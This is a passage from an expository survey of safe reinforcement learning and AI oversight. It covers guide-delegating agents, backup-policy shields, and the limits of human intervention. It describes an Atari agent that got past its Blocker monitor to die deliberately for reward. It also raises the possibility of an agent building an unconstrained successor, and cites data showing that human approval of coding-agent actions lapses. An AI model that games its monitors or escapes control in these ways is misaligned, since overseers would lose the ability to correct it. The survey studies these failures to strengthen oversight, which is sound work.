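*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the guide's policy. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the guide might take that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the action is safe, because the guide never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates the decision to the guide.

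Suppose the robot wants to drive through a doorway. One hypothesis is that the operator sometimes drives through it, and another is that the operator never does because there is a drop behind the door. The robot delegates to the operator. If the operator drives through, this refutes the second hypothesis, and the robot can use the doorway from then on.

The guide must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. Otherwise it can be mediocre. Kosoy's guarantee compares the agent with the best possible policy, so the agent can learn to do much better than its guide. Plaut and colleagues don't show this for their agent.

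For a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1, the agent's regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $\gamma$ is $1-10^{-6}$, the agent plans over roughly a million steps, and these expressions give a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations. The bound on delegations also grows with the number of hypotheses $N$, at least in proportion to $N^{1.5}$. With 1,000 hypotheses, this factor alone raises 32 delegations to about a million, roughly as many as the steps the agent plans over.

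Kosoy gives an explicit algorithm, which a computer can run if there are few hypotheses, states and actions. Problems with many independent facts quickly require too many hypotheses. The earlier example with 100,000 sections would need $2^{100{,}000}$ hypotheses, one for each combination of safe actions.

### Treating anything new as possibly fatal

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible environments whose behaviour may depend on the entire past. Their agent keeps the most probable of these world-models, adding them until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold $\beta$. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It defers to the guide if the guide seems likely to do much better, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

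Pessimism prevents new kinds of accident. Suppose nobody has ever driven the robot into the storeroom. One possible model matches the real world exactly until someone does, after which all rewards are zero forever. This model fits the evidence so far as well as the truth does, so the agent can't rule it out from experience. As long as the model is among those the agent considers, entering the storeroom has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or lets the guide decide.

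The same argument works for any event that a sufficiently simple computation can recognise, even if the designers never thought of it. If the model in which that event is fatal has prior probability $w$, then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is the first to cause the event})\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

With $w$ at one in a million, reducing this probability to 1% requires $\beta=0.99999999$.

The guide only has to avoid causing the catastrophe itself, and doesn't have to recognise or describe danger. This is a weaker requirement than the one on a human who watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. However, the protection lasts only until the catastrophe first happens. If the operator drives the robot down the stairs even once, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't do the same.

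Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches the guide's, and that the probability of a query goes to zero. They give no rate for either, so the agent might need the guide on most steps for longer than any robot's working life. These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because they hold for a fixed environment as time goes to infinity, whereas the theorem uses a different problem for each length of run. A computer can run the agent only with very simple sets of models.

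*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, proves a related result for a pessimistic imitator like the one described earlier. If an event would have been unlikely with the guide in control throughout, its probability with the imitator in control is also bounded above, and queries rapidly become rarer. Neither the environment nor the guide ever resets. The guide may act partly at random, but it must make the dangerous event unlikely. The imitator has no reward to pursue, so it has no incentive to improve on the guide. Its Bayesian calculations are also impractical in complex environments.

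### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves a similar effect more simply. All real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is now a large number that the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore believes that trying something new could gain it little but lose it a great deal. The agent maximises its expected reward, and a guide takes over whenever the expected value drops to $-1$ or below. Guides also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

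The safety guarantee is that the agent will never be the first to cause an event $E$ if

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is, and it leaves no probability of failure. But each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the required $L$, and the limit on the number of safety takeovers grows in proportion to $L$.

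Suppose the event takes 20 bits to describe, the environment takes 1,000 bits, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Even with $C$ set to zero, $L$ must be about a million, and the theorem's limit on safety takeovers is about 73 billion. That many takeovers would be a vanishing fraction of the steps in an infinite run, but the limit is too high to constrain a real one.

Ebtekar and Cohen describe the agent's regret against its best guide as of order $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, for any small positive $\varepsilon$. More exactly, this bounds the number of steps on which the agent's expected future reward is at least $\varepsilon$ below the best guide's. For a million steps and a very small $\varepsilon$, $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ is about 10,000. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent already in a trap could score well. Plaut and colleagues make the same criticism of Cohen and Hutter's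 reward guarantee. Only the safety theorem protects the agent from entering the trap.

The random takeovers also decline slowly. Under the schedule in the theorem, with $\gamma=0.99$, a guide has a 1% chance of taking over at step one million. If it does, it stays in control for about 230 steps. The agent then acts for about 99 steps on average before the next random takeover, so the guide is still in control about 70% of the time. This share falls to about 4% after a trillion steps.

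The ideal agent isn't computable, because its prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Approximating it with neural networks may be feasible, but Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They also point out that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may be kept from harmless achievements beyond the guides' abilities as well as from disasters. The agent could also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a guide that took over from the original might be unable to stop the successor.

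The guides must never cause the catastrophe, even when they take over partway through a run. This is a stronger requirement than acting safely when in control from the start, because a guide that takes over must continue from whatever situation the agent has created. If the handover comes too late, even a guide that has never had an accident may be unable to avoid one.

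## When does a backup policy keep the agent safe?

A backup policy prevents an accident only if it takes over in time and can then keep the system safe for as long as necessary. An *invariant set* for a backup policy is a set of safe states that the system never leaves while that policy is in control, whatever disturbances occur. If the delivery robot's backup policy only brakes, the set could contain every state in which the robot stands still on a level floor. Barrier functions learned from demonstrations also describe sets of this kind.

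A state is recoverable if the backup policy can take the agent from it to the invariant set without passing through an unsafe state. Software can look only a limited number of steps ahead, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) requires the backup policy to bring the agent to the invariant set within $N$ steps.

The gate then follows a simple rule:

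$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if the state after } a_{\text{task}} \text{ is recoverable}\\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Unlike SaGui's control-switch, which waits for a first safety cost, this gate acts on a prediction.

### Why the rule works

Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. There are two ways it can reach the next state:

1. *The gate allowed the task policy's action.* The new state is recoverable, because the gate checked this before allowing the action.
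2. *The backup policy acted.* The old state was recoverable, so the backup policy had a safe path from it to the invariant set. The new state is the next point on that path, or another state in the invariant set, so it is recoverable too.

By induction, every state the system visits is recoverable and therefore safe. The argument doesn't depend on how the task policy chooses its actions, so it holds even for an untrained neural network. An engineer has to verify only the backup policy and the gate, which can be much simpler than the task policy.

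The proof does need several other things to be true:

- The system starts in a recoverable state.
- The gate's predictions are correct for every disturbance that can occur, or err on the side of caution.
- The invariant set stays safe. If someone opens a trapdoor under the parked robot, it doesn't.
- The check covers the time between decisions, and the backup policy takes over without delay.
- The definition of "unsafe" includes every harm that matters, and the sensors can detect it.

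### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s. It can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², and the gate checks its actions every 0.1 seconds. The task policy proposes full acceleration. Before the next check, the robot would travel

$$2\times0.1+\tfrac12\times2\times0.1^2=0.21\text{ m}$$

and reach 2.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes $2.2^2/(2\times2)=1.21$ metres. The gate must therefore override the task policy if the robot is within 1.42 metres of the wall. If the task policy proposed to hold its speed instead, the limit would be 1.20 metres, so a gate that examines the proposed action can intervene less often than one that always assumes full acceleration.

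Now suppose the floor is slippery and the robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s². Stopping from 2.2 m/s takes 1.61 metres, and the correct limit is 1.82 metres. A gate that still uses 1.42 metres will let the robot accelerate when it is 1.43 metres from the wall. At the next check the gate overrides the task policy, but the robot is 1.22 metres from the wall and hits it at about 1.1 m/s. The induction fails one step earlier, when the gate wrongly classifies the next state as recoverable.

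If the designer had assumed the weaker braking from the start, this crash would not have happened. But the robot would then have to stay below full speed on another 40 centimetres of floor, even when the floor is dry.

### From Simplex to shielding

The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a sophisticated but unverified controller with a simple, trusted one. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region where that controller can stabilise it. This let engineers install new control software without first proving it correct.

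The US Air Force has applied the same principle in F-16 fighters since 2014 with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system predicts the path of a standard recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late for the manoeuvre to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The "task policy" is the human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system waits this long so that it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying.

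*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) traces shielding, the version of this idea used in reinforcement learning, back to Simplex. A classical shield is a monitor built automatically before training from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The model needs to describe only the dynamics that matter for safety, but it has to be available in advance and is often pessimistic. Computing the recoverable set exactly is also difficult for continuous systems, because the computation required by general methods grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

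Model predictive shielding checks only the states the agent reaches. At each step, it simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allows the action if the simulated run ends safely in the invariant set. The original method assumes known, deterministic dynamics. A later statistical version samples random futures from a known probabilistic model, which takes a lot of computation when the permitted risk is small. By the rule of three, confirming with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 simulated runs without a failure, and the method would have to repeat this for every decision.

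### Shielding with a learned model

Goodall's method removes the need for a known model. It learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict an outcome together with a measure of uncertainty, which is larger where data are scarce. The designer still has to supply a backup policy and its invariant set. Before each action, the gate does the following:

1. It predicts the state after the task policy's action, as an average with a region of uncertainty around it.
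2. It carries this prediction forward for $N$ steps under the backup policy, calculating the uncertainty directly instead of sampling.
3. It allows the action only if every predicted region lies within the safe set and the last lies within the invariant set.

Because the predictions are uncertain, the method works with a risk budget. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the permitted probability that recovery fails after the decision at step $t$. The probability of any failure is then at most the sum of these values:

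$$\Pr(\text{failure by step }T)\le\sum_{t=0}^{T}\epsilon_t$$

A total risk of 1% split evenly over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step. For a run with no fixed end, the permitted risk per step has to shrink over time. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest $\epsilon_t=6\epsilon/\bigl(\pi^2(t+1)^2\bigr)$, which adds up to exactly $\epsilon$ over all steps. With a total of 1%, this allows a risk of about 0.6% at the first step and about six in a billion at the thousandth.

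The guarantee assumes that the learned model's uncertainty is accurate and that predictions stay close to a Gaussian distribution. Goodall sets the size of the uncertainty regions using the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives about 4.3 standard deviations for a risk of 0.001%, but in a four-dimensional system about 0.11% of a Gaussian distribution lies outside an ellipsoid of that size. The one-dimensional calculation is right for the risk of crossing one flat boundary at one moment, but the risks from several boundaries and future steps add up.

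In tests on ten simulated control tasks, with five runs each, the shielded agent was safe in every evaluation at the end of training. On one obstacle course it earned an average return of 22.9, while PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm, earned 34.2 but was never safe. However, the shielded agent violated constraints early in training, before the model was accurate, and some of the data needed to make the gate reliable came from that period.

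### Spending the risk where it is needed

Giving every step an equal share of the risk budget can make the gate too strict. Suppose the robot has a budget of 1% for a 1,000-step trip, and only ten of those steps pass near the stairs, with a risk of 0.05% each. The whole trip carries a risk of about 0.5%, which is within the budget. But each of the ten steps exceeds its share of 0.001%, so the gate blocks the route.

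Goodall and Belardinelli instead keep a running balance of the allowed risk. At each step, their method subtracts only the risk of a violation at that step and adjusts the remaining balance to reflect that the agent has survived. Subtracting all the predicted future risk at every step would count the same danger repeatedly. For example, a single hazard ten steps ahead with a risk of 0.2% would use up the whole 1% in five steps, before the robot reached it.

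RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, which divides the risk among possible next states, on each of four small tasks with known dynamics. On a grid task with bombs, for example, it earned 26.3 against ProbShield's 19.0. RECREG's measured safety was above the required level on three tasks. On the fourth it was 95.1% against a requirement of 96%, a shortfall within the margin of error.

### Backups that the agent learns

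Many robots start without a verified backup policy. *Leave No Trace*, a 2018 method by Eysenbach and colleagues, learns one alongside the task policy. According to *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), this "reset policy" takes over when its own value estimate indicates that it could not return from a state. This switch therefore depends on estimates that are still being learned.

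Recovery RL, published by Thananjeyan and colleagues in 2021, uses a safety critic to estimate the risk of each action. If $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the critic learns

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[c+(1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\bigr]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. A recovery policy takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ makes distant dangers look smaller. With a factor of 0.95, a certain fall 20 steps ahead has a score of only 0.36, so a threshold of 0.4 would let the action pass. If recovery has to begin that early, the backup will come too late.

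The estimated risk of an action also depends on which policy is assumed to act afterwards. Recovery RL's critic evaluates the task policy and recovery policy acting together. Suppose the backup could almost certainly stop the robot after its next action, but the combined agent has a 5% chance of falling later because its gate is imperfect. The critic includes that later risk in its estimate for the present action and may block the action unnecessarily. RECREG evaluates an action only by whether the backup could keep the agent safe afterwards, and it trains the backup to maximise the probability that no violation ever occurs.

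RECREG has three modes, which need different amounts of prior knowledge:

| Mode | What the designer knows about the environment | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All transition probabilities | From the first episode |
| Model-based | Nothing exact; the agent estimates the probabilities | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Nothing exact; the agent estimates risk directly | Once learning has converged |

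The middle row hides a serious difficulty. The number of visits required for each state and action is of order

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2|S|\,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

where $H$ is the look-ahead, $\epsilon'$ the permitted error in the predicted risk and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 states, four actions, a look-ahead of ten steps, an error of 0.1% and $\delta=5\%$, this is about 90 billion visits, leaving out constants. The required visits also include driving over the edge of the stairs. The guarantee therefore can't protect an agent from a catastrophe in an environment it doesn't yet know.

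Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for camera images and video games, where tables of states are impractical. It reduced violations in the game Seaquest, but its safety depends on the accuracy of a learned world model.

### Overriding actions the critic doesn't understand

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) combines risk with uncertainty, much as ThriftyDAgger does, but its critic estimates both at once. The backup takes over if either exceeds its threshold.

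The SEVI experiments used two simulated tasks and a real robot arm that had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching a forbidden area. The table shows the average number of unsafe events during training. Both methods with a backup used the same recovery policy, so only their critics and gates differed.

| Task | No backup | Backup with a standard risk critic | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|
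| Removing a block from a stack | 270 | 220 | 154 |
| Placing a nut on a peg | 450 | 358 | 310 |
| Plugging in a USB connector | 56 | 35 | 15 |

SEVI had 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events than the standard risk critic. Most of the improvement came from the uncertainty test. Without it, SEVI had 234, 360 and 32 unsafe events on the three tasks, about as many as the standard critic. On the real robot, the final success rate also rose from 68% to 83%.

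These reductions are useful for a robot that might damage a connector. They would not be enough where an unsafe event could be catastrophic, since an average of 15 unsafe events still occurred in each three-hour training session. In a separate test with unfamiliar objects and cable layouts, SEVI's critic detected only 57% of unsafe USB runs, compared with 82% under familiar conditions. Shithil and Liu don't claim a formal guarantee.

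### Why the backup needs practice near failure

A backup policy acts mainly in states where something has already started to go wrong. If a legged robot's backup is trained only from an upright start, the robot may stand perfectly but be unable to recover halfway through a fall. This is the coverage problem again, except that dangerous states are now the ones the policy normally acts in.

Shithil and Liu trained their recovery policy on recordings of human operators using remote control to guide the robot back from states close to failure. They recorded 150 recoveries for each simulated task and 200 for the real-world task. They trained the policy offline because letting it experiment near failure could have damaged the robot.

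Daneshmand and colleagues trained their backup policies in simulation, starting from random joint positions, low body heights and tilted poses. They then used these policies to protect three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, which moves in a two-dimensional plane, and the four-legged Ant and Go1. The backup takes over when the robot's height and tilt move too far from its normal standing pose. SafeExplorer starts with a small permitted region and enlarges it during training.

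| Robot | Training falls with no backup | Training falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 |

SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of about 255, 43 and 21, excluding falls during the backup's own training. With those falls included, the factors are 21, 2.0 and 2.8. The larger factors are relevant if the backup can practise in simulation, or if many later training runs share it. The smaller ones apply to a single robot that has to learn everything in the real world.

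Random starting poses may still miss the states that the task policy will produce. The researchers therefore recorded the states in which the trained agents called the backup, and ran the backup again from each one. On Ant, the backup recovered from 91.3% of the states produced by SafeExplorer, against 70.4% for a variant that did not imitate successful recoveries. Both versions used the same backup, so the difference came from the states in which it took over. SafeExplorer also called the backup less often, 16,366 times against 35,150. These figures come from one representative run of each version, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs.

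A bad backup policy can be worse than none. On Ant, a simulated robot, an adaptation of Recovery RL fell 51,987 times, more than the agent with no backup, although it used the same recovery policy as SafeExplorer. On Walker2D, another simulated robot, weak backups led to about three times as many falls as unprotected training. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a backup before training the task policy, by starting it in states from which the robot would otherwise fall. On Walker2D, the share of falls a backup prevented in this test predicted how useful it would be, while the reward it earned in its own training did not.

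### When protection makes the agent timid

If the backup can recover from only a few states, the gate has to keep the agent in those states. Suppose the backup for the robot approaching the wall braked at 0.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². The robot would need $0.21+2.2^2/(2\times0.5)=5.05$ metres of clear floor before it could accelerate from 2 m/s. In a room four metres long, the gate would never allow that action, even though a better backup could make it safe.

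A short look-ahead has the same effect. With braking at 2 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the robot can lose at most 1 m/s in five steps. If the gate checks only five steps ahead under the backup policy, it can't certify any state faster than 1 m/s as recoverable, however far away the wall is. A longer look-ahead removes this limit but takes more computation.

In Goodall's experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the backup was a linear controller that kept the robot upright near a single pose. The robot stayed safe and earned the full 1,000 points for remaining healthy, but the gate overrode the task policy at every step. A better task policy would not have helped, because the recoverable set was too small. Goodall suggests richer or learned backups that can stabilise a robot over a larger region, though verifying their invariant sets is still an open problem.

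Uncertainty can also keep an agent too cautious. A gate that blocks unfamiliar actions creates a blind spot like IBRL's, because the agent never collects the data that would show those actions to be safe. A better simulator or a human demonstration could supply that data without the agent having to risk the actions itself.

### When the task policy depends on overrides

A task policy can come to rely on its backup, just as students learned to rely on EGPO's guardian. At the end of Goodall's training runs, the task policy was still unsafe without its shield.

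This doesn't contradict the safety proof, which allows for any task policy, but it means the backup has to stay in use after training. It also makes every flaw in the backup more dangerous. If a backup fails in 1% of takeovers, a task policy that needs rescuing 100 times an hour will have about one accident an hour, compared with about one every 100 hours for a policy that needs rescuing once an hour.

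Recovery RL records the task policy's *proposed* action as though the agent had carried it out, and treats the backup's intervention as part of the environment. A proposal to drive over the stairs then appears to lead to a safe stop. RECREG instead gives a rejected action a value of zero. Its theory assumes that rewards are never negative, so no action can have a lower value, and the task policy learns to prefer permitted actions that earn reward.

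SafeExplorer has to solve a related problem in policy-gradient learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to high reward. Standard updates assume that the task policy chose every action, so the backup's actions distort them. SafeExplorer uses

$$\nabla J_{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[R(\tau)\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal R}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of the whole run, including the parts the backup controlled, and $\mathcal R$ is the region in which the task policy acts. The task policy gets credit or blame only for its own actions, but it still learns from what happened after the backup took over.

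This formula optimises the two policies together, so it doesn't by itself teach the task policy to work without the backup. SafeExplorer therefore also trains the task policy to imitate the backup's actions, but only from successful recoveries. With the backup switched off after training, the Ant policy scored an average of 3,124 and fell 90 times in the tests, while the next-best variant scored 1,215 and fell 460 times. On Go1, SafeExplorer's policy performed worse without its backup, which still controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend leaving the backup on permanently.

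### When there is nowhere safe to stop

Most of these examples have a convenient invariant set, in which the robot stops or stands upright and stays there. Goodall's method builds its set around an equilibrium, a state that the system can hold with a constant action. An invariant set can also contain motion. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup policy might make it climb to a safe height and fly in circles.

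Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts. If the state includes the fuel level, the circling aircraft moves steadily towards danger and isn't in an invariant set. The backup has to be able to land the aircraft, and a state is recoverable only if the aircraft can still reach a runway. The gate may then have to check hours ahead, compared with about a second for the robot near the wall.

The submarine in Seaquest has a similar problem, since it can refill its oxygen only at the surface. Suppose it is 20 steps below the surface with enough oxygen for 19, and the gate looks 10 steps ahead. The submarine can no longer reach the surface in time, but the gate detects no danger. Goodall and Belardinelli's theory assumes that the look-ahead is long enough to reveal any unacceptable risk. In practice, they suggest increasing it until the agent is as safe as required. That is reasonable in a game,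 but not when testing could sink a real submarine.

On a motorway, safety also depends on other drivers. A car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind, so its backup policy has to allow for how they respond. If the designer assumes that they might do anything, no state is recoverable, because someone could ram even a parked car. The designer therefore has to assume some limit on their behaviour, such as a maximum reaction time, and the guarantee fails if a driver exceeds it. The backup may also have to find a gap and change lanes to reach the hard shoulder, which requires many of the task policy's skills and is much harder to verify than braking.

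## Why does human intervention scale poorly?

When nobody can write or verify a backup policy, a person can instead watch the agent and replace its dangerous actions. The person needs no model of the environment or formal definition of danger. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* and estimated how much human labour harder games would require.

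### A human overseer and a Blocker in three Atari games

The researchers wanted an agent to learn without a single catastrophe. Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so they chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result once the Blocker took over |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
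| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

Training had three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a Blocker, a neural network that imitates the overseer's decisions. They set its threshold low, so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it also blocked some harmless actions.
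3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The protected agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it with other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. So developers may not need to repeat the human oversight for each new agent, at least if the catastrophe is defined by something as simple as a position on the screen.

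### How the Road Runner agent got past its Blocker

In Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while fleeing a coyote. The researchers had declared dying catastrophic, but agents often discover that dying at the right moment makes them repeat part of Level 1, where they score more points than on the unfamiliar Level 2.

An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. This position looked different from the rest of the training images, which is presumably why the Blocker missed it.

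The agent found this gap without needing to know anything about the Blocker. It explored partly at random, and any death that the Blocker missed and that increased the agent's reward made the same behaviour more likely. A Blocker's accuracy on a fixed test can therefore be misleading, because a learning agent will repeatedly exploit the few errors that increase its reward.

Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. So the people overseeing the agent had made mistakes that raised the death rate, even though they were researchers watching a slowed-down game.

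### Why the Blocker had to stay

To test whether penalties would teach an agent to avoid catastrophes by itself, the researchers trained another agent that received the same kind of penalties but had no Blocker after the human left. Its catastrophe rate fell but did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the games, even though the penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than the most the agent could earn in an episode.

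In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no penalties for entering it. Further training can then make entering more likely again, until the agent enters and is penalised again. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

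The table shows how many catastrophes per episode the protected agent *attempted* after long training.

| How the agent chooses actions | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning. Attempts stopped only when the researchers also switched off learning, so an agent that keeps learning needs its Blocker indefinitely.

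### The cost of one more example

The main cost of this method is the time a person spends watching before the Blocker is ready. Let $t_{\text{human}}$ be the average time the person needs for each observation, and let $N_{\text{cat}}$ be the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. If the person has to watch $\rho$ observations to see one such attempt, the total time is

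$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker learned from 120 examples:

$$0.8\text{ s}\times166\times120\approx4.4\text{ hours}$$

The ratio was this low because an untrained agent blunders constantly. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone and $\rho$ had risen to about 100,000. Suppose the researchers had started with an agent that had already learned this in a similar game. Collecting the same 120 examples would then have taken

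$$0.8\text{ s}\times100{,}000\times120\approx111\text{ days}$$

That is 111 days without a break, or about 67 working weeks of 40 hours, to teach the Blocker one simple rule.

As the agent becomes safer, each further example of an unsafe action takes more of the overseer's time to collect. One example took about two minutes with the untrained agent and would take 22 hours with the trained one. The developer still needs the Blocker when the agent seems safe, because an agent that attempts an unsafe action once in 100,000 frames would make ten attempts in a million. Demonstrations by careful experts pose a similar problem because they contain few recoveries for an agent to learn from.

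Some dangers also appear only late in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, an agent can die by walking off ledges in many rooms, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that it might need 100 million frames to reach them all. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have to watch for two and a half years without a break.

On real robots, the operator often has to steer as well as watch. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao et al., 2026) measured how much steering was needed in HIL-SERL, a training method in which an operator takes over whenever it seems necessary. The operator controlled 34.3% of the robot's steps on average, ranging from 28.7% for picking up an eggplant to 49.8% for folding a towel.

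Operators often intervene because the robot isn't making progress rather than because it is in danger. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that an operator had to step in when the robot was about to hit an obstacle, hovered around one spot, moved away from its target or got stuck. They also name fatigue, uneven response times and labour costs as limits on training with human intervention, but don't measure them.

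### When there is no time to react

The formula accounts for the person's time, but slow reactions also limit what a person can prevent. At 0.8 seconds per observation, a robot that makes five decisions a second would have to run at a quarter of its normal speed for someone to check every decision. Saunders and colleagues could slow down a game, but a safety driver, who supervises a self-driving car from behind the wheel, can't slow down traffic. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice a danger and react, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 30 metres before it starts to brake.

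A software agent can usually wait for an answer, so the problem becomes delay. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in which Codex would have stopped 720 times to ask the user for permission. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took about eight seconds per decision during a simulated day of everyday tasks. At that pace, answering 720 requests would take about an hour and a half, and a technical command may well take longer to understand than an email or a purchase.

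### Watching when almost nothing goes wrong

A person who has seen thousands of safe actions in a row may stop looking closely. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The driver was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The Board called such distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works.

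One accident can't show how common such lapses are, but there is large-scale data from coding agents, which ask the user before they run certain commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests in its sample (99%).

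An experiment in the same report provides better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated approval the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and real users may be more careful. But the low stakes don't explain the decline over a session, because they were the same throughout. Part of the decline could still come from differences between testers, if those who clicked through requests fastest also saw the most requests.

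Yan's participants were much more alert. They decided on 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task they had set, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. The requests were few and plainly described, and more than a third overstepped the task, so refusing was a normal part of the job. The two studies used different people and different kinds of harm, but the contrast is what we would expect if people pay more attention when problems are more common.

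Developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. For six of the seven types of action, people who worked on safety-critical systems also skipped close review more often than other developers. The survey relied on volunteers and their own accounts, so it can't establish causes.

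Users may approve an agent's actions routinely because they have come to trust it, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may also reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Anthropic's usage data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, suggest that trust plays some part. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving actions in advance. This saves effort, but it means they have to react in time, as a safety driver does.

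### Harm that begins many steps earlier

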